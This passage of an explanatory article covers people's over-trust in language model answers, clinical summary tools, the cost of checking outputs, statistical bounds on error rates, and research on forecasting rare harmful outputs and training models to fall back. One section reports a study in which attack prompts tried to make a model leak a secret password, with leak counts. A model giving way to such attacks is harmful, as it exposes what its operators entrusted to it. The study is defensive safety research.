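| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated how often the models were right. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models' accuracy was only 50% to 63%. Overconfidence in a model would do less harm on questions it nearly always gets right.

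Longer explanations raised trust without helping people find errors. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words, and its short ones 34. Across the three models, participants were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones. They were least confident when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Their confidence distinguished correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for none, a difference that could be due to chance.

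### Clinicians and record summaries

Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a study of a tool that summarizes patient records in a system of seven hospitals. Of the clinicians asked, 97.8% found the tool easy to use. They have more expertise than survey participants and more reason to be careful, but 45.9% felt comfortable relying on it with little checking. An automated detector flagged 11.79% of 40,452 facts in the summaries as invented.

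The detector had agreed with physicians on about 97% of 295 facts from five summaries. Even if every disagreement was a false alarm and the rest of the summaries were similar, the true rate would be close to 9%. The tool was also inconsistent, since only 37.9% of regenerated summaries had the same meaning as the earlier version. More than half of the clinicians were therefore right to be wary, even though they found the tool easy to use.

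Researchers who ran a ten-week pilot at a Stanford hospital were more optimistic. They concluded, according to epocrates, that hospitals may be able to use such tools in active care with "minimal safety risk". But their safety results came from physicians, who can report only the errors they notice, whereas the detector in the seven-hospital study examined every fact.

Clinicians' impressions of the time saved were not very accurate. TechTarget reports that in the Stanford pilot, more than 65% of the clinicians thought the tool saved them time, and nearly a third put the saving at over 15 minutes per summary. The measured average was 2.9 minutes, which was not statistically significant. In *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries*, a study of outpatient clinics, 86% of clinicians rated a tool accurate and 95% rated it safe. Over half thought it saved time, but the average saving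 was 18 seconds per visit, which was also not significant.

A polished draft can also make people less likely to correct it. *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a trial on 100 hospital admissions. Residents edited a smaller share of the AI-generated summaries than of the physician-written ones, although senior physicians found more inaccuracies in the AI drafts. The published study, *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization*, reports about equal overall ratings for the two kinds of summary, so residents may have edited fewer of the AI drafts partly because they were better written.

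### Experience and disclosure

Students better understood why language models err after training small ones themselves. *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (2026) compared 162 pairs of students' explanations of model errors from before and after the training. Mentions of misconceptions, such as the belief that the model searches the web, fell from 37 to 10. The study did not test whether the students had learned to predict particular errors.

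Another reply is that models could disclose their uncertainty. Steyvers and colleagues began some explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and people adjusted their trust accordingly. They then simulated honest disclosure by keeping only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. For these responses, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. When UC Irvine (2025) announced the study's journal publication, Steyvers said that developers could train models to give such explanations.

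However, disclosure did not improve the participants' own answers. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Learning that an answer is doubtful helps only if the person can find a better one. The stated confidence must also track accuracy, and *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* found that the confidence reported by ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 did not.

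### What a check is worth

Suppose 2 answers in 100 are wrong, and a check costs $5 and always reveals an error. Checking all 100 answers costs $500. If a warning flag marks ten answers, including both wrong ones, checking only those ten costs $50. The total cost also depends on the errors that nobody catches.

| What the user checks | Cost of checking | Errors missed, on average | Total if an error costs $100 | Total if an error costs $1,000 |
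|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | 2 | $200 | $2,000 |
| All 100 answers | $500 | 0 | $500 | $500 |
| Ten answers at random | $50 | 1.8 | $230 | $1,850 |
| Ten flagged answers, including both errors | $50 | 0 | $50 | $50 |
| Ten flagged answers, including one error | $50 | 1 | $150 | $1,050 |

If an error costs $1,000, using a flag that misses half the errors is worse than checking everything without one. The flag would have to catch more than 77.5% of errors on average to be worth using alone.

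For a single answer, let $p$ be the chance that it is wrong, $L$ the loss from an uncaught error and $c$ the cost of a check. Checking pays when

$$pL>c$$

If an error costs $1,000, this means checking any answer with more than a 0.5% chance of being wrong. The average answer in the example has a 2% chance, so a user who can't tell which answers are safer should check them all. If an error costs $100, the cut-off is 5%, and only flagged answers are worth checking.

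Users can lower $L$ by keeping decisions reversible. If undoing an error costs $20, leaving all 100 answers unchecked costs $40 on average, which is less than checking ten of them. For example, a user might let a model draft an email or sort files into folders, but not send the email or delete the files. Reversibility saves nothing if nobody notices the error.

A check also has to be able to detect a wrong answer. Asking a second model takes little effort, but it may repeat the first one's error, as models from different families did on the hardest medical genetics questions. The contract, the patient's record or the cited paper is a better source because it is independent of the model's training. Consulting it takes more effort, so users will benefit most from it on answers where $L$ is high.

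### What a run without errors proves

Before relying on a model, users can test it on their own cases. If each answer has a probability $p$ of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

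Under what statisticians call the rule of three, a user who sees no errors in 300 tests can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, because a higher rate would have produced at least one error more than 95% of the time. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tests without an error. After 20 such tests, the error rate could still be as high as 14%.

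The rule assumes the tests are a random sample of the cases the model will be used on. If a user tests a form-reading model on 300 typed forms and sees no errors, the 1% limit applies only to typed forms. If the model misreads 40% of handwritten forms, and these make up half of the user's work, the real error rate could be 20%.

This is the strongest argument for users testing on their own recent cases instead of relying on a published benchmark. The cases should include awkward ones, roughly as often as they occur. If a user rewrites the prompt until the model passes a set of cases, those cases no longer count as a random sample, and the user needs new ones. Users also need to test again when the model is replaced by a new version.

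Each case also needs more than one run. *Beyond accuracy*, a medical education study from July 2026, gave twelve models the same task three times each. Several made no errors when they completed the task but failed entirely on another run. New cases are still needed, because asking one question 300 times puts a bound on the error rate for that question only.

### Forecasting failures too rare to test for

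A system that passes a million tests without a failure could still fail up to 30,000 times in ten billion uses, because the rule of three puts the upper bound on its failure rate at three per million. Jones and others (2025) proposed a way to get more information from the same tests: measure how close the model came to failing on each input, even if it never failed. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) study this method in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*.

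For a language model, let $p$ be the probability that a given prompt produces the harmful output. The method turns this into a risk score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$, and looks at the highest scores in the test. If $S(\tau)$ is the share of prompts with a score above $\tau$, the method assumes that among these high scores

$$\ln S(\tau)\approx a\tau+b$$

It fits this line to the test results and extends it to rarer prompts. Suppose one prompt in 100 scores above −3, a probability of about 2 in a billion, and one in 1,000 scores above −2.5, a probability of about 5 in a million. Each tenfold increase in rarity adds 0.5 to the score, so one prompt in a million should score above −1. Such a prompt has at least a 6.6% chance of producing the harmful output, even though a test of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have produced none.

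Like the rule of three, the forecast can fail when a dangerous kind of prompt is too rare to appear in the test, because the line then describes only the other prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, counting an offensive first word as the harmful output. The forecast underestimated the highest risk for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion weights.

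They changed the model instead of the forecast. They repeatedly split the training prompts at random into a small "test" set and a large "deployment" set, used the test set to forecast the highest risks in the deployment set, and adjusted the model's weights to reduce the forecast's error. The model could also have become more predictable by becoming more dangerous, so they blocked adjustments aimed at raising a prompt's risk.

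In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret. Especially effective attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 prompts usually contained at least one. The training being tested reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, while ordinary safety training, which only lowers the risks, reduced it by a factor of less than 6. In a version of the experiment using models with 4 billion weights, the original model leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 sampled replies, and the trained model leaked it in none.

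The results on real prompts were more modest. The first attempts ruined the models' replies. A gentler form of training preserved the replies and cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2. The largest trained model had 8 billion weights. The training also requires examples of the dangerous prompts, so it can't prepare a forecast for a kind of attack nobody has thought of.

### Training models to stop instead of guessing

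Developers can use a forecast to estimate how bad the worst failures may be, but users need to know which answer or action to distrust. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) train models to take a safe fallback when they are unlikely to succeed. For example, a model can undo its changes, tell the user it is stuck, or hand the task to another model. It receives a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error, and a value $c$ between 0 and 1 for the fallback.

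Simply maximizing the average reward often failed. In a maze where an agent could either find the goal or walk to a nearby safe square, two standard training methods with $c=0.4$ soon produced an agent that always walked to the safe square. Such an agent almost never reaches the goal, so training has almost no successes to reinforce. With $c=0.1$, one of the methods produced an agent that hardly ever used the safe square.

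The researchers instead maximize

$$(1-c)\ln p_S+c\ln(1-p_E)$$

where $p_S$ is the chance of success and $p_E$ the chance of an error. Raising the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2% adds as much to $\ln p_S$ as raising it from 40% to 80%. Even rare successes therefore have a strong effect on training, and the agent can recover from the habit of always falling back.

They applied the method to small language models, using an instruction in the prompt to set the level of caution. On problems from the AIME mathematics contest, the most cautious setting reduced wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%, while right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. If the least cautious setting always gave an answer, it was right about 21% of the time, and the most cautious setting about 18%. The most cautious setting would then answer about 27 problems in 100, and a third of those answers would be wrong. A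 user would still have to check every answer, but there would be about 27 instead of 100.
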